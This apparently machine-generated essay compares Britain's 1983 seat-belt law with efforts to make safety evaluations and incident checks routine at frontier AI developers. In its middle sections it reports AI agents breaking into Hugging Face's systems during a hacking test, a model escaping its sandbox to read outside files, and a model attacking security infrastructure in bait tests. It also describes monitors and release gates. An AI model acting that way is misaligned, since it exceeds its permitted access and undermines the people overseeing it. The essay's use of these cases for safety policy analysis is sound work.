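# Making safety checks routine in AI development teams: what the British seat-belt law can and cannot teach

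## What the seat-belt comparison claims about AI safety work

Since 31 January 1983 British law has required drivers and front-seat passengers to wear a seat belt. Harding (2018), in *35 years of car seat belts*, counts eleven earlier failed attempts at legislation, and according to Classics World objections about personal freedom prevailed for a decade. The law began as a three-year trial, and Parliament made it permanent in 1986. According to ETA (2023), many drivers complained that the belt restricted them or feared that it would trap them in a crash. Yet front-seat wearing rose from about 40% to about 90% soon after the law took effect, and a government press release, *Thirty years of seatbelt safety* (2013), reports that it stayed high. Harding calls buckling up "second nature" for most drivers.

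The comparison applies this story to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their safety work includes safety evaluations and incident checks. A safety evaluation tests, before or after release, whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to do it. An incident check is the routine of looking for, recording, investigating and reporting cases where an AI system did harm or nearly did. The law already covers some of this work. OpenAI (2026), for example, has published a framework that relates its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. People who make the comparison hope that a legal duty could make these checks routine, as the 1983 law made wearing a seat belt routine, so that staff carry them out without anyone having to argue for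 them each time.

Few writers have made the seat-belt case for AI teams in detail. Writing on AI policy often mentions car safety, but usually to make some other point. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) comes closest. It praises Volvo, which made the three-point belt standard in 1959 and let competitors use the design, and it proposes tax credits, government purchasing and prizes to bring about a "Volvo moment" in American AI. Its example is about rewarding manufacturers, not about laws on wearing belts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that benchmarks can validate an AI system as crash tests validate a car. An article in Lawfare takes as its model the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that pushed carmakers to adopt safety features. None of these discusses what drivers do without thinking. The seat-belt case is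 therefore an inference to test, and because no single text sets it out, its steps have to be written out first.

### The argument in four steps

1. A legal duty raises compliance. More of the people under the duty do the required thing than did it before, and they do it in substance as well as on paper.
2. Repetition makes the act a habit, an action that a familiar cue sets off automatically. If this is right, people should go on doing it when they are tired, hurried or thinking about something else.
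3. Visible compliance makes the act a social norm. People then follow it partly because they believe that others do, and that others would disapprove if they did not. For this they have to see each other comply, or at least hear about it.
4. The norm holds with little enforcement. Inspectors could turn to other things, and staff could come and go, without compliance falling much.

Each step can fail even when the earlier ones hold. For example, a company might run every required test while it fears a fine, then stop when the inspectorate loses its budget. That would be deterrence, meaning compliance that comes from the expected penalty, and it would satisfy only step 1.

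Step 4 makes the comparison attractive, but it is also the step that the British case supports least clearly. Thirty years after the law, the road safety minister Stephen Hammond credited high wearing rates to "effective enforcement and hard-hitting public awareness campaigns". RAC's *Seven-in-10 motorists think responsibility for passengers to ‘belt up’ should lie with the driver* describes belting up as second nature for most people, but argues that tougher law will not change the rest unless they expect to be caught. Perhaps habit is enough for most drivers and a minority still need policing. A country can tolerate such a minority among tens of millions of drivers, but it is harder to tolerate in an industry of a few companies, where the minority might be one of them.

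### One model release

Fastening a seat belt is a single movement that takes one person a couple of seconds, and nothing in an AI company corresponds to it. GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful case because the company delayed work on it after seeing test results.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, requires automated tests of every covered model, with warning scores fixed in advance. Experts can follow these with slower "deep dives". To learn what a capable attacker could get from the model, the testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. Even so, the company treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

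Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that the company worried the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it then broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

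Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when it could misbehave. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test and added bait that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. With production safeguards off, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI had turned an incident into an evaluation within weeks, which is roughly what a working routine should achieve.

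Testing is also spread over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports evaluations in seven areas. For the most serious risks, Anthropic generally tests several snapshots of a model during training, and outside evaluators contribute to the launch decision.

The results then go to people who did not produce them. At OpenAI, the automated scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, a second report describes the safeguards and the group judges whether they are enough. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision after receiving the group's recommendation. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated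 Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on the risk assessment and deployment plans, and inform the board afterwards. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. At both companies, the power to delay a release normally rests with executives who are also responsible for the business.

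A test result led OpenAI to delay its Astra model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its own framework required. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, and restarted one large training run only on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical finding and judged its new safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later, at first limiting the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The delay is weak evidence of a routine, because Astra was the first model OpenAI had ever placed at that level and the break-in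 had just given the company a separate reason for caution.

OpenAI's framework commits the company to documenting the reports that reach the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. The public system card from OpenAI (2026) has a dated change log, and its entry for 22 September notes updates to some alignment evaluations. Software also monitors the model at work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary during internal work sets off an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Unlike a seat belt, this monitoring uses substantial computing power every time, roughly 20% of the amount used by the work it monitors.

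Which incidents belong in the record is not fully settled. The EU's AI Act calls an incident "serious" if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that only the last category plausibly covers the Hugging Face break-in.

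A near miss fits even worse, because the harm did not happen. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated this as low severity but still published it. A log limited to actual harm would have left it out. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what industrial disasters can teach AI developers, points out that organisations with strong safety records treat near misses as information about the state of the system.

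Only part of safety work could become as automatic as buckling a seat belt. Staff could routinely test every new snapshot without debating whether it needs testing, pass on the results whatever they are, pause when an alert stays open, and write up near misses that hurt nobody. Choosing the tests still takes judgement. A team that had only run ExploitBench on Astra would have had a perfect score and little idea what it meant. Testing can also be too frequent. Anthropic once required a full round of evaluations every three months, but lengthened the interval because the pace pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A fixed habit could also get in the way of good evaluation, which has to change with the model, whereas a seat belt works the same way on every trip.

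### Habit, norm, rule and gate

When people call a check "routine" they may mean any of four things.

| | What makes the check happen | In a car | In an AI team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | A familiar cue sets it off without a decision | The driver sits down and reaches for the belt | An engineer saves a new snapshot of a model and starts the standard tests before doing anything else |
| Norm | People believe that others do it and would disapprove of anyone who did not | A passenger buckles up because everyone else in the car has | A researcher reports a model's odd behaviour because colleagues report theirs |
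| Rule | A written requirement tells people to do it | The legal duty of 1983 | OpenAI's instruction to pause if nobody can clear an alert within 30 minutes |
| Automated gate | A machine or program blocks the next step until it is done | An ignition that stays dead until the driver fastens the belt | Software that keeps a new model from staff until it has passed an evaluation |

The rule in the last column is real, but the habit and the norm are invented examples, because one would have to watch a team at work to see either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists something similar to the gate, "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", among the precautions for Astra. This is a gate if software does the blocking and a strict rule if a manager does. The idea is old. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 principle of machine guarding that a worker whose act is essential to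 safety should find it "mechanically necessary" to perform that act before going on.

The four also fail in different ways. A habit is lost when the person who has it leaves, while a group's norm can outlast every member if newcomers pick it up. Legislators cannot enact a norm directly, and Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as something to install, like an operating system. A rule stays on paper whoever leaves, but people can fail to meet it. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a scheduled round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company judged the risk minimal, which is believable, but it had missed a rule that it wrote itself only a year before.

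A gate does not depend on anyone remembering a check, but somebody has the authority to open it. Large internet companies have faced this problem in site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running. As Kroll and colleagues describe it, leaders agree in advance on how much failure they will tolerate, and teams delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. Executives can often override the limit, but the process is deliberately burdensome and includes a review afterwards. Even this gate depends on a norm, because staff must accept delay as a normal part of the job.

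According to the seat-belt argument, a rule creates a habit, which then becomes a norm. A law that required gates, which are software checks that block the release of untested models, could depend much less on habit because engineers would have to test anyway. But the software can confirm only that a test ran and what it scored, and can't make anyone think about the result.

The word "normalisation" is awkward here because it has two nearly opposite uses. In the seat-belt story, a safe practice spreads until people do it, and expect it of each other, without deliberating. In her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used "normalization of deviance" to describe how breaches of a safety standard came to seem normal because nothing had yet gone wrong. A few engineers warned repeatedly about launching in the cold, but the launch went ahead.

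Repetition drives both processes, and both can happen in the same team at once. Staff might run every required test on time while getting used to dismissing alerts that have always been false, or to accepting a score slightly over the limit because the last one did no harm. The result would be ritual compliance, in which people still carry out checks that no longer affect decisions. OpenAI's 30-minute rule offers some protection, since it makes a pause the default whenever the team is unsure. The rule was new in August 2026, and it will be harder to follow once a team has sat through many false alarms.

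## How a legal duty could become a habit and a norm

A seat-belt law can work because drivers fear a fine, because the law changes what they expect of each other, because they wear a belt so often that it needs no thought, or because other people would disapprove if they didn't. While the police are checking, drivers wear belts in all four cases, so belt use alone doesn't show which of these is the reason. The four cases differ once the checking stops, which is the situation step 4 of the seat-belt argument covers.

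### Deterrence

Economists treat a penalty as a price. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more by it than by spending their time and money in some other way. What they weigh against the gain is the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of the penalty

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which is an expected penalty of $100. Breaking the rule therefore pays if it saves someone $150, but not if it saves them $80.

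Suppose that skipping an evaluation lets an AI company release a model two weeks early and earn an extra $20 million. If the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the fine must exceed $200 million to make skipping unprofitable. If the regulator then loses its inspectors, the chance falls to zero and no fine is large enough. If deterrence were the only reason to comply, compliance would then fall to what it would have been without the law.

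The fall need not be immediate, because people respond to the chance of being caught as they perceive it. In *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, Barnes, Williams and colleagues switched police patrols on and off at random across 15 crime hot spots and found that the leftover effect peaked when patrols had been absent for four days. An AI company would probably hear on the news that its inspectorate had closed, but a release or two might pass before anyone acted on it.

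The formula also treats a small chance of a big fine and a big chance of a small fine as equal deterrents, but in practice they aren't. In his review of the research, Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Becker's model can explain this only by supposing that offenders like risk, so that a rare heavy penalty deters them less than a frequent light one. Nagin's explanation in *Deterrence* seems to fit companies better. Getting caught brings censure and a loss of standing whatever the sentence, so the certainty of getting caught accounts for most of the deterrence. He cites a field trial in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail got people to pay overdue fines. He also notes that much longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. This evidence is about individuals, and a company with a legal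 department may weigh a large fine more coolly. Still, it suggests that a regulator would do better to read every evaluation report than to threaten an enormous penalty it rarely imposes.

How often people face the choice matters too. If the chance of punishment for one offence is p, Stigler notes, the chance of at least one punishment in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A driver who makes three trips a day makes about 1,000 a year. If the police catch one unbelted trip in 1,000, a driver who never wears a belt has about a 63% chance of a fine within the year. A company that skips four evaluations a year at the same odds has a 0.4% chance. To raise that to 63%, the regulator would have to catch about 22% of skipped evaluations. Stigler saw that criminals who offend rarely and for large sums benefit from this, and skipping a release evaluation is likewise a rare offence with a large gain. But model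 releases are few and public, so a regulator could ask for the paperwork on every one, which no police force could do with car journeys.

Stigler makes two other points about the limits of penalties that apply here. The first is that if a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. By the same logic, a law that imposes the same heavy penalty for every breach gives a company that is already late with its tests little reason to finish them. The second is that some promises, such as a promise to be creative, are nearly impossible to enforce. Much of the value of an evaluation comes from somebody thinking up a test that nobody had tried, so the fear of a fine is more likely to make companies run tests than to make them design good ones.

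### Law as a signal

A law's expressive effect is its influence on behaviour through what it signals, such as approval, apart from its penalties. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) that legislators can use a statute to make a statement about acceptable conduct, and that this can shift a norm even where officials seldom enforce the statute. His *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996) gives a reason to expect such shifts: people often follow norms they have little allegiance to, so existing behaviour may be less stable than it looks.

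A law can also change what an act means. In *The Regulation of Social Meaning* (1995), Lawrence Lessig described taxi drivers in Budapest who took it as an insult when passengers fastened their seat belts. Once the law requires belts, a passenger can buckle up without implying anything about the driver. An AI researcher who asks for another round of tests may likewise seem to be accusing the people who trained the model. A legal duty to run the tests gives her a reason to ask that has nothing to do with her colleagues.

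McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, describes a mechanism that works even on people who don't care about approval. If drivers haven't settled on a side of the road, a government can settle it by announcing "Drive on the right". Each driver then expects the others to keep right, so she keeps right too for her own safety. The announcement has made keeping right a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to expect each other to choose it.

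Driving on the right involves no conflict of interest, but most situations do. McAdams gives the example of a smoker and a non-smoker in an airport lounge, each of whom can insist or yield. If both yield, each gets 1. If only one insists, that person gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both insist, there is a scene and each gets −2. If the other person yields with probability p, yielding is worth p on average and insisting is worth 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2, so insisting is better only when p is above two-thirds. A no-smoking sign can lead non-smokers to expect smokers to yield, and smokers to expect non-smokers to insist, so both act as expected even when no official is present.

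The same game could arise inside an AI company. A product manager wants to release on Tuesday, a researcher wants another week of tests, and neither wants an argument in front of the executives. A legal duty to finish the tests would make the researcher more willing to insist on them, and the manager would be more likely to expect that. This may be the most plausible way for a law to change a team's daily work, and the effect would not end as soon as inspections stopped.

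McAdams acknowledges that the old convention is also a focal point. If smokers have always got their way, only observation can show whether a no-smoking sign will change that. The laboratory evidence is encouraging. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) found that messages without any sanction moved players towards the outcome named in the message, even when the players could see that it had been chosen at random.

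Signals do little when each side gains by breaking the rule whatever the other side does. McAdams calls this a problem of cooperation, as opposed to coordination, and accepts that solving it may take sanctions. If AI companies would each gladly spend a month on tests provided their rivals did the same, a law could get them to do it by making each expect it of the others. But announcing a law would not be enough if each company preferred to skip the tests even when its rivals ran theirs.

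Cooter (1998), in *Expressive Law and Economics*, similarly concludes that an unenforced law brings modest benefits at best if a group has only one stable level of compliance. If it has two, the law can tip the group from the low level to the high one. Cooter (2000), in *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law*, explains that disobeying becomes less attractive as more people obey, because the remaining offenders attract more complaints. In his illustrative figures, obedience falls to zero if people expect fewer than 20% to obey, and settles at 50% if they expect more. Adding a legal penalty lowers the tipping point to about 15% and raises the higher stable level to about 65%. His real example is an ordinance in Berkeley, California, that required owners to clean up after their dogs. Officials never issued a citation, yet the pavements became much cleaner, apparently because residents grew bolder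 about complaining.

With those numbers, compliance should fall from 65% to 50% if the penalty is removed, and then stay there, because 50% is still far above the 20% at which compliance would collapse. This differs sharply from what deterrence alone would predict. Formally repealing the law is more dangerous than quietly failing to enforce it, because people may take repeal as a sign that everyone else is about to stop complying. Cooter adds that pronouncements work only when people believe the officials who make them. If a government announces evaluation duties and companies visibly ignore them, its next announcement will probably be less effective.

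### Habit

Psychologists use the word "habit" more strictly than most people do. In *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* (2007), Wendy Wood and David Neal describe a habit as a learned link between a response and the context in which a person has often made it. The context can be a place, a preceding action or the presence of particular people. At first the person acts for a reason, perhaps fear of a fine. After enough repetitions, the context triggers the response directly, and the person no longer has to think of the reason.

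If a behaviour has become a habit, ending enforcement should not change it as long as the cue is still there, which is a stronger prediction than any of the other mechanisms supports. People may even continue for some time after the law is repealed, since they weren't thinking about it anyway. Habits are much less likely to survive a change of setting, because someone who moves to a new job loses many of the old cues.

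Seat belts fit this account very well, because sitting down in the car is always the cue and a driver does it several times a day. In *How Are Habits Formed* (2010), Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked volunteers to repeat a simple act every day, such as drinking water after breakfast. The act typically took 66 days to become about as automatic as it was going to get, though the time ranged from 18 to 254 days. A driver who makes three trips a day puts on a seat belt 66 times in about three weeks.

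A release evaluation has no such cue. It might start with a calendar date, a message from a product manager or somebody's judgement that training has gone far enough, and a different person may start it each time. The response takes many people days or weeks. At four rounds a year, 66 repetitions would take sixteen and a half years. Lally's volunteers were doing much simpler things, so that figure can't be taken literally, but a more complex task would hardly become automatic faster.

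Engineers are more likely to form habits around smaller acts they repeat often, such as starting the standard tests on a new snapshot or opening an incident form whenever an alert closes. Incident checks therefore seem to suit habit formation better than release evaluations do, but engineers could just as easily get into the habit of dismissing false alerts.

### Norms and thresholds

Cooter distinguishes a mere regularity in behaviour from an obligation. Men take off their hats in a boiler room because it is hot and in church because they think they ought to, and only the church case is a social norm in his sense. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, say that a paradigm for analysing norms has proved "surprisingly difficult" to find.

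The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri at least explains social norms in terms of beliefs a researcher could measure. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she argues that people follow a norm only if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they should follow it too, and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). People who lose either belief no longer prefer to comply.

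Imagine a researcher who writes up every near miss because she sees her colleagues' reports in a shared log and thinks they would look down on her if she kept quiet. She is following a norm, so if she learns that half of them stopped months ago, she will probably stop too. She would carry on if she were acting from habit or private conviction. Ending enforcement affects a norm only by changing what people expect their colleagues to do and to disapprove of, so the norm may be unaffected if nobody notices that enforcement has ended.

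Norms therefore depend a good deal on what people can see. Anyone can look through a windscreen and check for a belt, but safety evaluations run on private servers, and a rival company sees only what the developer publishes. A duty to publish results may do more to create a norm between companies than a duty to run the tests. Norms also depend on whose opinion people value. Nadler (2017) argues that people's response to law depends on their commitments to particular groups, and Cooter thinks that colleagues, friends and family shape a person's values far more than a remote state can. An AI researcher may care much more about what other researchers think of skipped tests than about what a legislature thinks.

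Expectations of this kind can make a group's behaviour change suddenly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person at 0 breaks a window unprompted, the person at 1 joins in, then the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one person, because everybody else would be waiting for at least two rioters. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as peaceful citizens watching a troublemaker, even though the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

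The same model can describe running safety tests instead of rioting, and it shows how a brief period of enforcement could have a lasting effect. In the second crowd, only one person runs the tests. If a law threatens a fine that persuades just one of the two people with a threshold of 2, two people comply, which is enough for the other person with that threshold. That makes three, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until all 100 comply. If legislators repeal the law the next day and nobody's threshold changes, everyone carries on, because each person can see 99 others complying and nobody needs more than 99.

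The same arithmetic can also undo compliance. If one of the people at threshold 2 leaves and is replaced by someone who never complies, the person at 99 sees only 98 others complying and stops. The person at 98 then sees 97 and stops, and so on until one person is left. If the refuser had instead replaced the person at threshold 50, 50 people would have kept complying. A group is therefore most vulnerable to losing the people who will comply when few others do. Turnover, the share of a team in a given year who are newcomers, does no harm in this model as long as the newcomers are willing to copy what they see.

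Granovetter's crowd is unusually fragile because every person is only just persuaded. If nobody's threshold were above 80, 19 people could stop and the rest would carry on. But professional norms do sometimes break this way. Cooter describes how established American law firms refused to organise hostile takeovers until one firm did, and then almost all of them followed. He thinks most lawyers had valued the norm only because it helped their income. A norm might break even more easily in an industry with few companies.

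### The work behind a routine

Thresholds deal with whether people join in, but people also need to know how to run an evaluation. Carl May and Tracy Finch developed normalisation process theory to explain why some new practices in health care become routine while others fade after the pilot. Their *Implementing, Embedding, and Integrating Practices* (2009) sets out four kinds of work that people have to do: coherence, cognitive participation, collective action and reflexive monitoring.

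Coherence means that staff understand what an evaluation is for and how it differs from the tests they already run. Without that understanding, they will accept a perfect score that ought to worry them. Cognitive participation means that somebody commits to leading the evaluation and the others accept it as part of their jobs rather than a favour to the safety team. Collective action is carrying out the evaluation, which takes computing power, skilled people and enough trust between teams for one to rely on another's results. Reflexive monitoring means reviewing whether the evaluation found anything or changed any decision, and altering it if not. Anthropic was doing this when it gave up quarterly rounds of evaluations.

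A legal duty can secure some parts of a safety check much more easily than others. An inspector can check that a company carried out an evaluation and can demand a written review. Understanding and commitment are much harder to inspect, though a law might help indirectly by giving the safety team more standing. A law that ensures only that companies carry out evaluations is likely to produce ritual compliance.

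May and Finch also hold that a practice stays normal only while people keep putting effort into it, so even an established rule will not sustain itself. On their account, a practice can survive the end of enforcement if managers keep providing staff and time, but it is at risk when the next budget is set. The theory is more useful for listing what can go wrong than for predicting when it will. After any failure, researchers can find some kind of work that people neglected, so evidence is unlikely to refute the theory outright.

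### What each mechanism predicts

Real laws work through several of these mechanisms at once, so a single observation rarely shows which one is responsible. Timing helps a little, since a jump in compliance within days of a law's start is too quick for habit and must come from deterrence or changed expectations. Compliance that persists after enforcement lapses is evidence against deterrence alone, but it is consistent with all the other mechanisms. A change in a group's membership is more informative, because people take their habits with them when they leave, while a norm can remain in the group. Each row below assumes that only one mechanism is acting.

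| Mechanism | Enforcement lapses | Legislators repeal the rule | Some people are exempt | Membership changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Compliance falls once people notice, to the level before the law | The same fall, probably faster because everyone hears at once | Exempt people stop and the rest carry on | Little effect, since newcomers face the same penalty |
| Expressive law | Compliance holds, or slips a little, while people still believe the signal | It may drop sharply, because repeal is a signal too, but a convention that suits everyone survives | The signal weakens for everyone if the exemption looks arbitrary | Newcomers comply if they know the rule and believe others follow it |
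| Habit | No change while the cue remains | Little change at first | People with the habit continue even when exempt, while those who were always exempt never form it | Compliance falls with each departure until newcomers have had enough repetitions |
| Social norm | Compliance holds while people see others comply and expect disapproval | It holds or collapses, depending on what people now expect of each other | Visible exemptions erode compliance among people who are not exempt | The norm survives if newcomers copy the group, but a few refusers can unravel it |
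| Organisational routine | It holds while managers keep providing staff and time | It fades as managers move those resources elsewhere | Exempt teams never build the routine | It survives if newcomers learn the purpose, and otherwise decays into ritual compliance |

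## Seat-belt wearing in Britain before and after the 1983 law

Britain has never repealed its seat-belt law or stopped enforcing it, so the British record can't show directly whether a habit or a norm would survive without the law and its enforcement. It does show how fast drivers complied and how little policing that took. The law worked less well for others, such as rear passengers, and that difference helps narrow down why it worked so well for drivers.

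### Persuasion before compulsion

The UK has required front seat belts in new cars since 1967 and extended the rule a year later to newer cars already on the road, according to *Seat Belts*, a chronology by the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA). Wearing them remained voluntary. During the 1970s, the "Clunk Click" television commercials encouraged people to wear seat belts by showing what happens when a crash throws someone through the windscreen.

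Campaigns of this kind persuaded a minority of drivers to wear seat belts and then stalled. David Ennals, a former cabinet minister, told the Commons in 1981 that ten years of campaigns had raised the wearing rate from 14% to 33% (Hansard, 1981). He also cited a Wessex health authority study, which concluded that only a law could raise the rate above a third. Mackay (1987), in *Seat belt legislation in Britain*, put voluntary wearing in the 1970s at about 30% and judged that the campaigns had made hardly any difference.

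Most of the bills to make wearing compulsory failed for procedural reasons rather than because a majority opposed them. RoSPA lists one that the government withdrew in 1976 because it needed 100 MPs and only 99 would turn up. Another won its second reading by 110 votes, but its sponsors later abandoned it because too few MPs were in the House. The Lords voted one bill down by 55 to 53. Harding's count of 11 failures may be low, since the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) counts 13.

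In 1981 Lord Nugent, RoSPA's president, attached an amendment to the government's transport bill. The Lords passed the amendment by 132 to 92, and on 28 July the Commons accepted it by 221 to 144, although both the government and the official opposition were against it. It set a maximum fine of £50 and exempted drivers who were reversing, people on local delivery rounds and anyone with a suitable medical certificate. It also provided that the regulations would lapse after three years unless both Houses voted to keep them. This allowed doubters to vote for an experiment and gave the government a deadline for finding out whether it had worked.

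Opponents expected the law to be unenforceable. The Conservative MP Ivan Lawrence warned that even if wearing rose to 80%, the law would make criminals of more than five million drivers and set motorists against the police. Roger Birch of the Association of Chief Police Officers had already answered this in *The Times*, writing that the law would be largely self-enforcing, that "a friendly word of advice" usually worked for this type of offence, and that prosecution would be a last resort. If drivers responded only to the expected penalty, announcing this in a national newspaper would have risked reducing compliance.

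### From 50% to 93% in a month

The transport minister Lynda Chalker gave Parliament the official wearing rates in two written answers in April 1983. One covered 1982 (Hansard, 1983), and the other covered the first three months of 1983, using observations at 55 sites (Hansard, 1983). Hansard (1986) gives the result of a survey of about 100,000 vehicles.

| Cars and light vans | Drivers wearing belts | Front passengers wearing belts |
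|---|---|---|
| Most of 1982 | 36–38% | 37–40% |
| December 1982 | about 42% | about 46% |
| January 1983 | 50% | 51% |
| February 1983 | 93% | 92% |
| March 1983 | 95% | 95% |
| April 1986 | 94% | 94% |

Voluntary wearing passed 40% in December 1982, according to the ministers' own department, although ministers later told Parliament that it had never exceeded 40%. Chalker attributed the rise to people anticipating the law. In January, half of drivers were wearing belts, though the law was in force only on the last day of the month. About an eighth of drivers had therefore started wearing belts before anyone could fine them.

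The rest of the rise came almost at once, and on every kind of road. Blakemore quotes the Department of Transport's breakdown in *Trial Goes Full Circle*, an article in the trade magazine *Commercial Motor*. Seat-belt wearing rose from about 50% to 97% on motorways, and from 25–30% to 90% on minor roads in built-up areas, where drivers had seen less need for a belt.

Wearing rose too quickly for habit to explain the increase, though habit may explain why it stayed high afterwards. According to Hansard, the MP George Robertson told the Commons in January 1986 that most motorists gave no more thought to their belts than to shutting the car doors. He was hardly neutral, since he chaired a club for people who had survived crashes because of their belts, and nobody seems to have measured how automatic wearing a belt had become.

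### How little policing it took

The police prosecuted 7,262 people for not wearing a belt between 31 January and the end of 1983, and courts convicted 6,826 of them. The expected penalty was therefore small. Lawrence said that the law affected more than 20 million people. If 5% of 20 million never wore a belt, a million people were breaking the law, and their chance of prosecution over those eleven months was about 0.7%. Even at the maximum fine of £50, the expected penalty was about 36p. This estimate is crude because it leaves out police warnings and the embarrassment of being stopped, but the expected penalty would still be small if these were ten times as bad as the fine.

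Drivers couldn't have known in February 1983 how rarely the police would prosecute. The government had just spent £680,000 on publicity, and belt wearing was easy to see from the pavement, so people may well have expected strict enforcement. Fear of a fine could explain some of the initial jump. But if it had been the only reason, wearing should have fallen as drivers found out how few were prosecuted, and it was still at 94% three years later.

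The minister David Mitchell, who opened the 1986 Commons debate, gave another explanation. He argued that most people had all but decided that belts were sensible and that the law "clinched" the decision for them. He added that the police had found the law "almost entirely self-enforcing". Before the law existed, Ennals had offered some evidence for this view from a MORI poll, in which 48% of drivers supported compulsion and 39% opposed it. The supporters included people who did not wear a belt but said they would if the law required it. Peter Griffiths, an MP who opposed the law, thought that the unconvinced half of motorists had given in because the British are law-abiding and because traffic police can easily spot an unbelted driver.

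The law's existence and the publicity around it seem to explain the speed of the change better than enforcement does. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a legal duty on AI developers without a large inspectorate. But the 1983 law was easy to obey. Most cars had been fitted with belts for years, and wearing one cost nothing. Nobody had to give up a journey to comply, whereas an AI company might have to delay a release.

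### What the law did to casualties

To show Parliament what the trial had achieved, the government commissioned an independent analysis from two statisticians at the London School of Economics, James Durbin and Andrew Harvey. Harvey and Durbin (1986), in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, analysed monthly casualty figures with what statisticians call a structural time-series model. Such a model splits the figures into parts that each have a plain meaning:

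log of casualties = trend + season + measured influences such as traffic + λ × law + noise

The variable "law" is 0 for every month before the law took effect and 1 for every month after. The trend and the seasonal pattern can drift over time. The model estimates from the data how casualties would have changed without the law, and λ measures the step change when it took effect. A λ of −0.26, for example, means a fall of 23%, because e to the power −0.26 is about 0.77. But λ also includes the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time.

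Blakemore gives their estimates of the change in the number of people killed or seriously injured. The number fell by 23% for car drivers and 30% for front passengers. In light goods vehicles, it fell by 20% for drivers and 22% for passengers. Among people the law did not cover, it rose by 3% for rear passengers and 5% for cyclists, and fell by 0.5% for pedestrians. These three changes were small enough to be due to chance.

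Scott and Willis (1985) reached a similar result in *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation*, a study from the government's road laboratory. They estimated about 7,000 fewer deaths and serious injuries in the law's first year, including around 500 fewer deaths, and found no convincing evidence of harm to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

The falls are large, but simple arithmetic predicts more. Later research suggests that a belt prevents about 60% of injuries, fatal or not, in the front seats. If wearing rises from 38% to 95%, front-seat casualties should then fall by 44%:

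1 − (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4) ÷ (0.62 + 0.38 × 0.4) = 0.44

Belts in 1983 may have been worse than later ones, which would explain part of the gap. The people who still refused to wear a belt may also have been the most likely to crash, or drivers who had just started wearing one may have been taking more risks.

### The risk-compensation dispute

John Adams, a geographer at University College London, had argued for the last explanation, known as risk compensation, since before the law began. In his view, a driver with a belt will go a little faster or brake a little later, just as a climber with a harness will attempt a harder route. The driver gets some of the benefit, and pedestrians and cyclists bear some of the added risk. Blakemore quotes him as saying that British road safety campaigns had mainly moved risk from people in vehicles to people outside them.

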